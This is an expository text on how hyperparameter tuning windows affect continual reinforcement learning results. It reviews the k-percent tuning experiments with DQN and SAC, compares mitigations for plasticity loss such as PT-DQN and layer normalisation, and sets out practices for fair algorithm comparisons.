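Non-stationary Catch, which Mesbahi and colleagues also call dancing catch, uses a 10-by-5 board. Objects fall from the top, and the agent moves a paddle along the bottom, earning +1 for each catch and −1 for each miss. A perfect agent would catch every object, and one that moves at random would catch about a fifth. The task regularly swaps parts of the observation, about 1,000 times in a full run, so the agent must keep relearning part of what it sees.

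The first version of *Tuning for the Unknown* (Mesbahi, Mastikhina and colleagues, 2024) reports that DQN with lifetime-tuned settings stayed stable throughout. With one-percent tuning, it did as well or better at first, but its performance collapsed soon after the first 100,000 steps. None of the three selection rules prevented this collapse.

The timing of the collapse may partly reflect how the settings were chosen. A candidate that collapses inside the selection window gets a low score, but one that collapses just after it can still be chosen.

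The paper's appendix lists the settings for each agent:

| Setting | One percent, area under the curve | One percent, final 10 percent | One percent, best worst seed | Long-run settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Exploration rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Initial buffer fill | 256 | 1,000 | 256 | 1,000 |
| Adam's beta2 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.999 |
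| Adam's epsilon | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 |
| Batch size | 256 | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| Buffer size | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The main text gives an initial fill of 0 under two of the rules, but the appendix gives 256, which is one batch. The difference matters little, because an agent can't draw a full batch from an empty buffer.

The learning rate is the most likely reason for the collapse, because it is the only setting on which all three short-tuned agents differ from the agent that lasted. Under the final-10-percent rule, only the learning rate and the exploration rate differ. An experiment that changed one setting at a time could confirm this, but Mesbahi and colleagues don't report one.

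Adam's constants look less important here. The best-worst rule selected a beta2 of 0.9, equal to the usual beta1. Matching the two is half of the remedy that Lyle and colleagues used when a network had to memorise changing labels, but DQN still collapsed with this setting. The search also included a much larger Adam epsilon of 0.1, but no rule selected it.

The Catch result supports the claim that settings chosen on a short run can fail later, but it isn't evidence that default settings fail in long, changing tasks. The cautious long-run settings include the usual library values for beta2 and Adam's epsilon, and they lasted through about a thousand changes in this one experiment. In the appendix, these settings are labelled "default" in one place and described as lifetime-tuned in another. The experiment doesn't test DQN's published defaults, which use a different optimiser, learning rate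 and buffer size.

The evidence doesn't favour one selection rule either. Mesbahi and colleagues say in the first version of their paper that the best-worst rule was less effective in Catch than the other two, but in the later version they say it was more effective.

### Cart-pole and collapse in a fixed environment

In Continuing Cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it, and the physics never changes. The agent earns a reward of +1 for every step on which the pole stays up. If the pole tips more than 24 degrees, the reward for that step is 0 and the pole returns to its starting position.

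DQN tuned on one percent of the run also declined here, so a long run can expose bad settings even when the environment stays the same. DQN's targets and training data still change in a fixed environment.

The decline is larger than it looks in the published curves, which run only from 0.88 to 1.00. The score is the share of recent steps on which the pole was balanced. If each fall counts as one unbalanced step, a score of 0.99 means a fall about every 100 steps, while 0.88 means one about every 8, so an agent near the bottom of that range can hardly balance the pole.

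The Catch and Cart-pole experiments don't directly show that the network lost plasticity, because Mesbahi and colleagues didn't train copies of it on probe tasks. Too high a learning rate can also make value estimates unstable, even in a network that could still learn well at a lower rate.

### Jelly Bean World and the four-legged robot

Jelly Bean World is an endless grid of coloured items, much like the world in which Steinparz and colleagues tested DQN and PPO. The agent sees the 11 by 11 squares around it and moves one square at a time. Some items always give a reward of +0.1, while the rewards for others alternate between −1 and +2. Mesbahi and colleagues chose a window of 20 percent of the run so that each candidate would be tested on both sets of rewards once.

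They selected the settings by the worst seed's performance in the last tenth of the window. DQN with the selected settings again did better than default DQN at first but worse over the whole run. Its learning rate was 0.001, ten times the default.

The selection rule may have contributed to this. The last tenth of the window starts 120,000 steps after the first swap, so a candidate could recover slowly and still score well. Including a change in the window doesn't guarantee that the score will reward quick adaptation.

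In the robot experiment, SAC's task changed from walking to running at step 500,000. With one-percent tuning, SAC learned to walk faster than it did with its published default settings. Its performance then dropped, and it learned almost nothing about running.

This is weaker evidence, because the search could not have selected the published settings. The candidates included neither SAC's default learning rate of 0.0003 nor its default buffer of a million transitions. The largest candidate buffer held 10,000 transitions, which barely restricts the agent in a tuning run of 20,000 steps, but over a million steps the agent must discard nearly all its experience. A search that included larger buffers might have led to a different result.

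The first version of the paper also tested SAC on four robot tasks without a switch. On the running cheetah task, SAC with one-percent tuning beat the default settings early on but soon stopped improving. It learned almost nothing on the other three. Ten thousand training steps may be too few to distinguish good settings from bad ones in such tasks. The selected learning rates support this suspicion, ranging from 0.000001 for the four-legged running task to 0.01 for the cheetah and a hopping robot.

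### Longer tuning windows

Mesbahi and colleagues repeated the Catch and Cart-pole experiments with eight tuning windows, ranging from 1 percent of the run to all of it. Plain DQN generally performed better over the full run when they tuned it on a longer window. Tuning on shorter windows tended to lead to higher learning rates, less exploration and an earlier start to training. In Cart-pole, for example, the selected exploration rate was 0.01 when they tuned on 1 percent of the run and 0.1 when they tuned on all of it.

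These choices make sense if only the early part of the run counts. A high learning rate brings quick progress, and random actions reduce reward immediately, while the benefits of exploring may come much later. But SAC's very low learning rate on the running task shows that a short window doesn't always favour fast learning. If no candidate makes much progress, the best score may be due to chance.

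More tuning data didn't always lead to better settings. In Cart-pole, Mesbahi and colleagues found that DQN with CReLU units, which keep half of each layer's outputs active, did better over the full run with a 5 percent window than with a 10 percent window. The candidates' scores were very close:

| Period measured | Settings from the 5 percent window | Settings from the 10 percent window |
|---|---|---|
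| First 5 percent of the run | 0.9921 | 0.9911 |
| First 10 percent of the run | 0.9926 | 0.9942 |

Each set of settings scored best over the period used to select it, by at most 0.0016. The 10 percent scores correspond to one fall about every 135 steps and one about every 172. Mesbahi and colleagues suggest using more seeds and a selection rule that also accounts for how much a candidate's results vary between seeds. This could matter a great deal for SAC, whose settings they selected with only three seeds.

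### PT-DQN's two networks

One of the mitigations in these experiments, PT-DQN, divides the work between a permanent and a transient network. Nishanth Anand and Doina Precup designed it after a theory of the brain in which one system builds up general knowledge slowly and another learns new information quickly. Its value estimate is the sum of the two networks' outputs:

$$q(s,a) = q_P(s,a) + q_T(s,a)$$

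The permanent network $q_P$ stays fixed most of the time, while the transient network $q_T$ learns to correct the error that remains in the sum of their estimates. At intervals, the agent trains the permanent network to reproduce this combined estimate on recent data. It then shrinks or resets the transient network's weights to prepare it to learn something new.

In an idealised example that ignores later rewards, the reward for an item in Jelly Bean World alternates between −1 and +2. The permanent network might settle at the average of 0.5. The transient network adds 1.5 while the item is good and subtracts 1.5 while it is bad. When the reward switches, an ordinary network has to change its estimate by 3, but a transient network that has just been reset has to change its output by only 1.5.

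PT-DQN also adds settings, including a second learning rate and the interval at which the agent shrinks the transient weights. In Jelly Bean World, the candidates for this interval included 150,000 steps, which is how often the rewards swap. A designer who didn't know the schedule would have no particular reason to try that number. The appendix doesn't show whether the search selected it.

### Which mitigations held up

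Mesbahi and colleagues tested PT-DQN alongside several remedies described earlier, including weight penalties and two kinds of normalisation. For DQN, they tuned each remedy within the same limited window. For SAC, they added remedies to the settings already selected for the plain agent.

| Mitigation | Catch, 1 percent | Cart-pole, 1 percent | Jelly Bean World, 20 percent | SAC, walking then running, 1 percent |
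|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | Good | Slowed the decline | Helped | Helped somewhat |
| Penalty towards initial weights | Good | Slowed the decline | Best result | Worse than plain SAC |
| CReLU | Good | Good under one rule out of three | Good, then collapsed after the third swap | Best single mitigation |
| Layer normalisation | Failed under two rules out of three | Good under all three rules | Failed | Not tested |
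| PT-DQN | Good | Good, and steadier under two rules | Helped | Not applicable |
| Weight normalisation | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Weak alone, best when combined with CReLU |

PT-DQN has the most consistent record, but the comparison isn't entirely even. In Catch, it had a fixed buffer of 100,000 transitions, ten times the size selected for plain DQN. In Jelly Bean World, the listed values allow 432 combinations of settings for PT-DQN but only 48 for plain DQN. Mesbahi and colleagues did halve the width of PT-DQN's layers there to compensate for its second network.

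The results for layer normalisation vary the most. It was among the best methods in Cart-pole, but in Jelly Bean World it did worse than the other mitigations and at times worse than plain DQN. This may be because weight growth steadily lowers the effective learning rate of a normalised network. That could keep an agent stable in Cart-pole, where nothing changes, but make it learn too slowly in an environment where it has to keep relearning. The networks with layer normalisation that failed in Catch had larger weights, which fits this explanation, though nobody measured their effective learning rates.

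However, layer normalisation did fairly well in Jelly Bean World when Mesbahi and colleagues chose its settings from 1 percent of the run. CReLU did poorly at 1 percent but improved with longer windows. The ranking of methods therefore depends on the window as well as the environment, and a failure at one value of $k$ doesn't show that a method is unsuitable for the task.

The first version of the paper also includes a task in which a robot has to escape from bumpy terrain that differs in each episode. None of the mitigations tested on this task improved on plain SAC with one-percent tuning. The selected learning rate was 0.00001, a thirtieth of the default. Methods that preserve a network's ability to learn may not help much if the learning rate is too low for the network to use that ability.

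### Equal success under lifetime tuning

Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues make a stronger claim in *Position*, the version of the paper published in 2025. They report that all the algorithms they tested succeeded equally under lifetime tuning, but that algorithms designed for continual learning outperformed the standard ones when tuning was limited to a fraction of the run. They offer this as an explanation for the field's mixed progress.

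In Catch, for example, a researcher who can test the whole run will find the learning rate of 0.0001, which keeps plain DQN stable and leaves little for a mitigation to fix. One-percent tuning gives plain DQN a learning rate that is too high, so a mitigation can help by making the agent less sensitive to that mistake.

Lifetime tuning measures how well an algorithm can perform with suitable settings, while k-percent tuning also measures how well it performs with unsuitable ones. A designer who already has reliable long-run settings may care more about the results of lifetime tuning.

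Lifetime tuning doesn't always make methods perform equally well. Dohare and colleagues also tuned over their full series of ImageNet tasks, and still found large differences between methods. Their experiment used supervised learning, so it doesn't contradict the 2025 result, but it shows that good settings can't always make a standard algorithm work well. Simple environments such as Catch and Cart-pole also have a maximum score, so several methods may look equal because they all come close to it.

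### Measurements of the short-tuned networks

Mesbahi and colleagues argue that k-percent tuning can also help researchers study why networks fail. Every selected agent did relatively well during the tuning window, so a later failure is less likely to come from an agent that was never able to learn. The researchers measured the networks of DQN agents with mitigations and compared these measurements with the agents' scores.

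Agents with larger weights tended to score worse in all three environments, as did agents whose weights had moved further from their starting values. A higher share of inactive units went with worse scores in Jelly Bean World but better scores in Cart-pole. Lyle and colleagues found similar reversals among their 128 agents.

Some correlations also changed between versions of the paper. In Catch, more nonzero gradients correlated with worse performance in the first version but with better performance later, after Mesbahi and colleagues had added layer normalisation, PT-DQN and another selection rule. Large weights correlated with low scores in both versions, but they may not be the cause, because a high learning rate can both make the weights grow and destabilise the agent.

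### Objections to a short tuning window

A short window may contain none of the changes that matter later. The window used to tune SAC covered only walking, and in Jelly Bean World a window of 1 or 5 percent of the run ends before the first swap. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives a practical example with PPO learning to park a car. Settings found for perpendicular parking also worked for diagonal parking, but parallel parking required different learning rates, larger buffers and batches, and longer training.

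Mesbahi and colleagues suggest choosing $k$ so that the window includes some changes but not all of them. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) similarly tunes continual methods on the original task and the first new one. This requires knowing when the first change happens, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible elsewhere. The paper tuned standard PPO on the original task alone, so the continual methods had an advantage before the test began.

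Missed changes can't explain the failures in Catch and Cart-pole, however, because the window in Catch covered ten swaps and Cart-pole had no changes. In both cases the short window sampled the environment fairly but ended too early to show how the agent would behave after millions of updates.

The choice of $k$ is also somewhat arbitrary. One percent meant 100,000 steps for DQN but only 10,000 training steps for SAC, which had the harder task. Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues (2025) raise a related problem in *The Cell Must Go On*, which uses AgarCL, a test environment based on the online game Agar.io. They ask what length of run should guide tuning in a continual problem, and warn that tuning on a shorter interval risks overfitting the settings to it. An agent in AgarCL could in principle survive forever, so a run has no natural total length from which to take a percentage.

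Testing several values of $k$ is a partial answer, and Mesbahi and colleagues recommend it as a way to understand an algorithm. It can show whether a method works with a range of windows, as PT-DQN and layer normalisation did in Cart-pole, or only with long ones. But it gives up much of the saving in computation, and a researcher who tries many windows could report only the one that makes their method look best.

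Another objection is that the outcome is built into the procedure. Researchers who select for early performance will tend to get agents that learn quickly at the start, so it is hardly surprising that some fail later. Mesbahi and colleagues accept that the failure of standard agents may seem obvious. They reply that several simple mitigations did well under the same restriction, so the test is hard but passable. This is a good defence of k-percent tuning as a test of robustness, but it is less convincing as evidence that standard agents are poor continual learners, since plain DQN did well in Catch with a lower learning rate.

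The experiments also used small networks. In Catch, the network had two hidden layers of 32 units, and even in Jelly Bean World the largest layer had 512. Mesbahi and colleagues didn't test k-percent tuning on Atari, where much of the evidence on plasticity loss comes from. Small networks made it practical to test hundreds of combinations of settings, but the best settings for small networks may not suit larger ones.

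The best learning rate also varies between small environments. *Forager* (2026) is a lightweight test environment in which the agent sees only part of the world. In its experiments on never-ending relearning, the selected learning rate for both plain DQN and DQN with CReLU was 0.003, the highest of five candidates and 30 times the rate that kept working in Catch. A low learning rate is therefore not a safe choice for every long run. Mesbahi and colleagues conclude that the field needs agents that have fewer sensitive settings or can adjust their settings while they run.

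## What a fair comparison of continual learning algorithms requires

Mesbahi and colleagues show that the way researchers choose settings can determine which algorithm looks better. A fair comparison has to control for this. It also needs suitable baselines, separate measures of different failures, and tests on more than one kind of change.

### One set of results with different winners

The invented scores below are for a plain agent and for the same agent with a mitigation, each tested at three learning rates. "Early" is the average score over the first 1 percent of the run.

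| Learning rate | Plain agent, early | Plain agent, whole run | Mitigated agent, early | Mitigated agent, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 30 | 68 | 20 | 55 |
| 0.001 (library default) | 50 | 40 | 45 | 72 |
| 0.01 | 45 | 10 | 60 | 25 |

Researchers could choose the learning rates in several ways and then report the whole-run scores:

| How they choose the learning rates | Plain agent | Mitigated agent | Winner |
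|---|---|---|---|
| Library default for the plain agent, whole-run tuning for the mitigated one | 40 | 72 | Mitigated, by 32 |
| Best early score for both | 40 | 25 | Plain, by 15 |
| Best whole-run score for both | 68 | 72 | Mitigated, by 4 |

If the plain agent keeps the library's default learning rate, the mitigation appears to add 32 points, but 28 of them come from that rate being a poor choice for the plain agent. Early tuning makes the mitigated agent do worse than the plain agent, because the learning rate that suits it best at the start works badly later. Mesbahi and colleagues found the opposite, so a short tuning window does not automatically favour mitigations.

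### Equal effort in the search for settings

New methods often come with carefully chosen settings, while the baseline is run with settings from an older paper. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) examined how tuning affects offline policy learning, where an agent trains only on recorded data. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, usually trying about 200 combinations of settings for each algorithm on each dataset.

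With the original code and published settings, the algorithm BCQ did better than the algorithm IQL across 49 datasets. After tuning, IQL did better, but the tuned versions also used different code, so the settings may not explain the whole reversal. Behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, had often ranked near the bottom in earlier comparisons but ranked closer to the middle in these continuous control experiments.

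A short search can find good settings before it gives a reliable ranking of the algorithms. In tasks with continuous actions, most of the improvement in scores came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking took longer to settle. In tasks with discrete actions, the ranking settled faster, mostly within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising.

A fair comparison must count a mitigation's own settings as part of the hyperparameter search. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, count 16 settings in DQN and 25 in Rainbow. Adding one setting with five possible values makes a full grid five times as large, which gives the more complicated method five times as many chances to score well. Adkins and colleagues also found that whether plain PPO or a modified version ranked higher depended on how many settings they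 tuned for each environment.

Hakhverdyan (2024), in *Accounting for Hyperparameter Tuning in Online Reinforcement Learning*, tested an automatic search for Double DQN settings on a simple task, driving a car up a hill. The search found a good learning rate within five trials, but needed more than 20 when it tuned several settings together.

One fair rule is to give every method the same number of tuning trials, all of the same length. If a method has more settings, its trials cover a smaller share of the possible combinations, but a designer using that method would face the same problem.

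The search should also include the baseline's optimiser constants. Otherwise a remedy can get credit for gains that come from better constants, as with the equal betas in the PPO variants of Dohare and colleagues. Mesbahi and colleagues avoided this problem in Catch by searching the same values of Adam's beta2 and epsilon for plain DQN and the mitigations.

Tuning only the learning rate may favour one method over another. Omi and colleagues found that most algorithms were sensitive mainly to one to three settings, but these often differed between datasets. They also checked whether their best trials clustered near the limits of their search ranges, which would have suggested that better values lay outside, and found no consistent sign of this. Unless a paper reports its search ranges, readers can't tell whether the search could have found good settings.

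### Separate runs for choosing and reporting

The best score in a search is usually too high, because luck partly determines which candidate wins. Suppose 30 candidates are equally good, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10. If the researcher averages three runs per candidate, the averages have a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{3}$, or about 5.8. The highest of the 30 averages will typically be about 12 points above the true score. With 100 equally good candidates, it will typically be about 14 points too high.

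New runs with the chosen settings remove this bias. Mohamed and colleagues did this in AgarCL, where an agent controls cells that grow by absorbing food and smaller cells. In each of several small games that test particular skills, they tuned the algorithms with three random seeds, then ran the selected settings ten more times to measure performance.

Repeating an experiment with new random seeds doesn't make a comparison fair if the settings suit only one series of tasks. *A continual learning survey* (2019) criticises the common practice of choosing settings with validation data from every task, because a continual learner isn't supposed to have access to data from previous tasks. The survey warns that the practice may produce over-optimistic results.

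Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, tuned image-classification algorithms on one series of tasks and tested them on another. Both series had the same number of tasks and the same number of classes per task, but the images came from different classes or datasets. For each algorithm, they tried 30 random combinations of settings and ran each one with five task orders. They ran more than 8,000 experiments.

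On the series used for tuning, newer algorithms generally did better than older ones, as their original papers had reported. But on a new series of ten tasks, the newer algorithms FOSTER and MEMO did worse than several older ones. Another new algorithm, BEEF, sometimes failed to train. One older method did well on both series, but it enlarges the network for each task.

This is good evidence that the published rankings don't carry over to new tasks. It is weaker evidence that unsuitable settings caused the change, because the rankings might have been different on the new images even with settings tuned for those images.

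### Baselines that reset or stop learning

A continual agent should do at least as well as one that relearns from scratch whenever the task changes. Abbas and colleagues only estimated this reset agent's scores. Running it with several seeds would make the comparison more reliable.

The reset agent's settings also need to be tuned separately. It has only one visit to learn each game, so it may need a higher learning rate than an agent that trains without resets for the whole experiment. Because the reset agent is told when the task changes, it is a reference point rather than a fair competitor for an agent without that information.

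Researchers can also test whether an environment requires continual learning by stopping an agent's learning partway through. Mohamed and colleagues trained PPO in an easier version of AgarCL and froze its policy after 32 million or 48 million steps. With eight computer-controlled opponents, the frozen policies initially did well but eventually collapsed. With four opponents, the frozen policies did not collapse, so a good score in the four-opponent version is little evidence that an agent can keep adapting.

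Simple methods are useful baselines too. In one set of tests, Cha and Cho found that iCaRL, an established continual learning algorithm, usually did worse than mixing stored examples from earlier tasks into the training data.

### Measuring reward, plasticity and forgetting separately

In the easier version of AgarCL, plain PPO's reward began to fall before 100 million frames. Mohamed and colleagues didn't see this fall when they added Shrink and Perturb, ReDo or continual backpropagation. The difference suggests that plain PPO was losing plasticity, but they didn't test the cause, and none of the versions performed well. Training copies of the networks on probe tasks could have shown whether PPO had become worse at learning.

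Forgetting needs a separate measure. Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026), in *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, measure it in image classification by comparing the best accuracy a network ever reached on each earlier task with its accuracy at the end. For $T$ tasks, average forgetting is

$$\bar F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{t\le T} A_t^{(i)} - A_T^{(i)}\Big)$$

where $A_t^{(i)}$ is the accuracy on task $i$ after training on task $t$. A network that falls from 90 to 60 percent on an earlier task has forgotten 30 percentage points. One that never got above 60 percent and stays there has forgotten nothing, although both end with the same accuracy. Low forgetting is therefore a good sign only if the network learned the task well in the first place.

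In reinforcement learning, researchers could use the same formula with rewards instead of accuracies. They would need to test the agent on old tasks with learning switched off, because otherwise it could relearn them during the test.

### Enough runs to see small differences and rare failures

In the invented example, the mitigated agent led by 4 points after whole-run tuning. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of the difference between two averages of $n$ runs each is

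$$10\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Suppose one agent leads another by 4 points on average, and each agent's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across runs. With five runs per agent, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 6.3 points, which is larger than the lead. About 50 runs per agent would reduce it to 2 points, making a 4-point lead reasonably convincing.

Running more seeds can't make up for a poor search for settings. Omi and colleagues found that scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92 percent of the algorithm and dataset combinations they examined. Among the best quarter of settings, however, the two were about equal. The number of seeds therefore matters much more once each method has good settings.

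Averages can also hide failures. Adkins and colleagues ran every combination of settings 200 times in each environment, but left out combinations that diverged in more than 10 percent of runs. For the rest, they averaged only the runs that did not diverge. A combination that diverged in 5 percent of runs could look reliable. Researchers who exclude failed runs should report how many they excluded, because someone who deploys a single agent could get one of the failures.

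### More than one rate and kind of change

Many tests switch suddenly between tasks, which can favour methods designed for sudden switches. For example, resets were not the best choice in Chua and colleagues' experiments with gradually changing robots.

AgarCL also changes gradually, partly because of the agent's own success. A cell with mass $m$ moves at a speed of $100/m^{0.439}$, so at a mass of 1,000 it moves about a fifth as fast as at its starting mass of 25. The agent's view also widens as it grows. There is no clear moment to reset a baseline agent, so researchers would have to try several fixed intervals.

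The choice of tasks can change which algorithm wins, even when the tasks stay the same during training. Omi and colleagues drew random groups of 10 from their 57 continuous control datasets. In about 25 percent of these groups, the algorithm that came first overall on the 57 datasets lost to another on both summary measures. With groups of 20, this happened about 15 percent of the time. For each of three algorithms, they could also find a group of 10 or 12 datasets on which it came first.

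Rankings can also depend on how much of the network the researchers train. Iordache and colleagues compared five continual learning methods on five image datasets, with 11 task orders for each. They trained only the last of the network's eight blocks of layers in some runs, and more blocks or the whole network in others.

The average Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings ranged from 0.49 on one dataset to 0.79 on another, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means exactly opposite ones. If there are no ties, an average of about one in four pairs of methods changed order on the first dataset and about one in ten on the second.

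Iordache and colleagues used the same settings regardless of how many blocks they trained, so some methods may have done worse relative to the others because the settings no longer suited them. The network also started from random weights, so the frozen blocks had never learned anything useful. Some of the changes in ranking were between methods with very similar average accuracies.

These two 2026 studies show that rankings can depend heavily on how researchers run a comparison. Iordache and colleagues trained image classifiers, and Omi and colleagues trained agents on fixed datasets. Neither study tested long-running reinforcement learning, so they can't show how large the effect is for an agent such as DQN in that setting.

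### What other tuning methods assume

K-percent tuning assumes that the start of a run is a useful guide to the rest. Other methods rely on different assumptions:

| Method | What it tests | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on one series of tasks and testing on another | Whether settings transfer to new tasks | The designer can build a series that resembles the real one |
| Measuring sensitivity | How much an algorithm gains from separate tuning in each environment | The chosen environments represent those that matter |
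| Tuning online | Performance with the cost of the search included | Scores from trials at different times are comparable |
| Transferring settings from a smaller task | Performance without a search on the full task | The smaller task makes similar demands on the agent |

To measure sensitivity, Adkins and colleagues first rescale the scores so that they are comparable across environments. If $\Gamma(e,h)$ is the rescaled score in environment $e$ with settings $h$, and there are $N$ environments, the sensitivity is

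$$\Phi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_e \max_h \Gamma(e,h) - \max_h \frac{1}{N}\sum_e \Gamma(e,h)$$

An algorithm's sensitivity to its settings is its average score with the best settings for each environment, minus its best average score with one fixed combination of settings. Suppose one combination scores 0.9 in the first environment and 0.3 in the second, while another scores 0.5 and 0.8. Tuning for each environment gives an average of 0.85, and the best fixed combination averages 0.65, so the sensitivity is 0.20.

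Adkins and colleagues tested seven versions of PPO on five simulated robots, with 625 combinations of four settings. PPO updates its policy using the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action was than the policy's average. Every method of rescaling this estimate improved PPO's tuned score but increased its sensitivity, so part of the improvement depends on tuning the agent for each robot.

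An algorithm that does equally badly with all settings has a sensitivity of zero, so the measure is useful only alongside performance. The runs also lasted just 3 million steps, about when the ant robot's reward peaked in the constant-friction experiment by Dohare and colleagues, so a low sensitivity doesn't rule out a later collapse. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends sensitivity analysis for understanding algorithms, not for supporting claims that one achieves the best score.

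Hakhverdyan counts the steps used for tuning as part of the agent's lifetime. In one experiment, the agent had 3 million steps in total. It tried each combination of settings for 200,000 steps, starting from scratch each time, and used the best combination for the rest of the run. If it used 1 million steps for the search, it could try only five combinations.

SAC often did about as well when five of its settings had to be tuned as it did with its defaults. PPO did much worse when seven settings had to be tuned than when only the learning rate did. This disadvantage would not have shown up in a comparison that left out the resources used for tuning.

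Restarting wastes experience, so Hakhverdyan also let the agent keep its weights and stored data between trials. If a new combination of settings lowered the score by more than about 10 percent, the agent went back to its earlier weights. This worked fairly well for SAC but not for PPO, including in a small grid world that never ends.

The 10 percent rule could miss a slow loss of plasticity because it compares each trial only with the last accepted one. Ten successive drops of just under 10 percent would all pass but leave the agent with about 35 percent of its original score. In a changing environment, a combination might also score well only because the task was easier during its trial.

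To avoid tuning the agents for one particular run length, Mohamed and colleagues transferred settings from one of AgarCL's small games to the full game. Each run of the full game lasted 160 million frames, which took SAC more than a week on a single machine.

The researchers describe the small game as the one most similar to the full game, but it has no opponents, viruses or steady loss of mass, so settings tuned on it may have suited the full game poorly. DQN, PPO and SAC all failed to learn an effective policy in the full game. But they also struggled in several small games for which the researchers had tuned them directly, so poor settings are unlikely to be the only reason they failed in the full game.

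*A continual learning survey* proposes choosing settings as each new task arrives, using only that task's data. The procedure first finds a good learning rate for the task, then sets the protection against forgetting as high as possible and lowers it if the network can't learn well enough. This avoids tuning on future tasks, but Cha and Cho point out that it requires extra training and adds new settings.

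### When whole-run tuning is useful

Hakhverdyan accepts tuning in a separate phase for finding out how well an algorithm can perform, if researchers can run the task many times. Whole-run tuning also helps researchers study why networks fail. If an agent's performance declines with every reasonable combination of settings, bad tuning is less likely to be the cause.

A designer who can test an agent only briefly before deployment needs to know how well it will do with settings chosen from limited evidence. Researchers can report the scores from both whole-run and early tuning, and the gap between them. In the invented example, the plain agent scores 68 with whole-run tuning and 40 with early tuning, a loss of 28 points. The mitigated agent falls from 72 to 25, a loss of 47. The mitigated agent can achieve the higher score, but the plain agent is the better choice for a designer who can see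 only the first 1 percent of the run.
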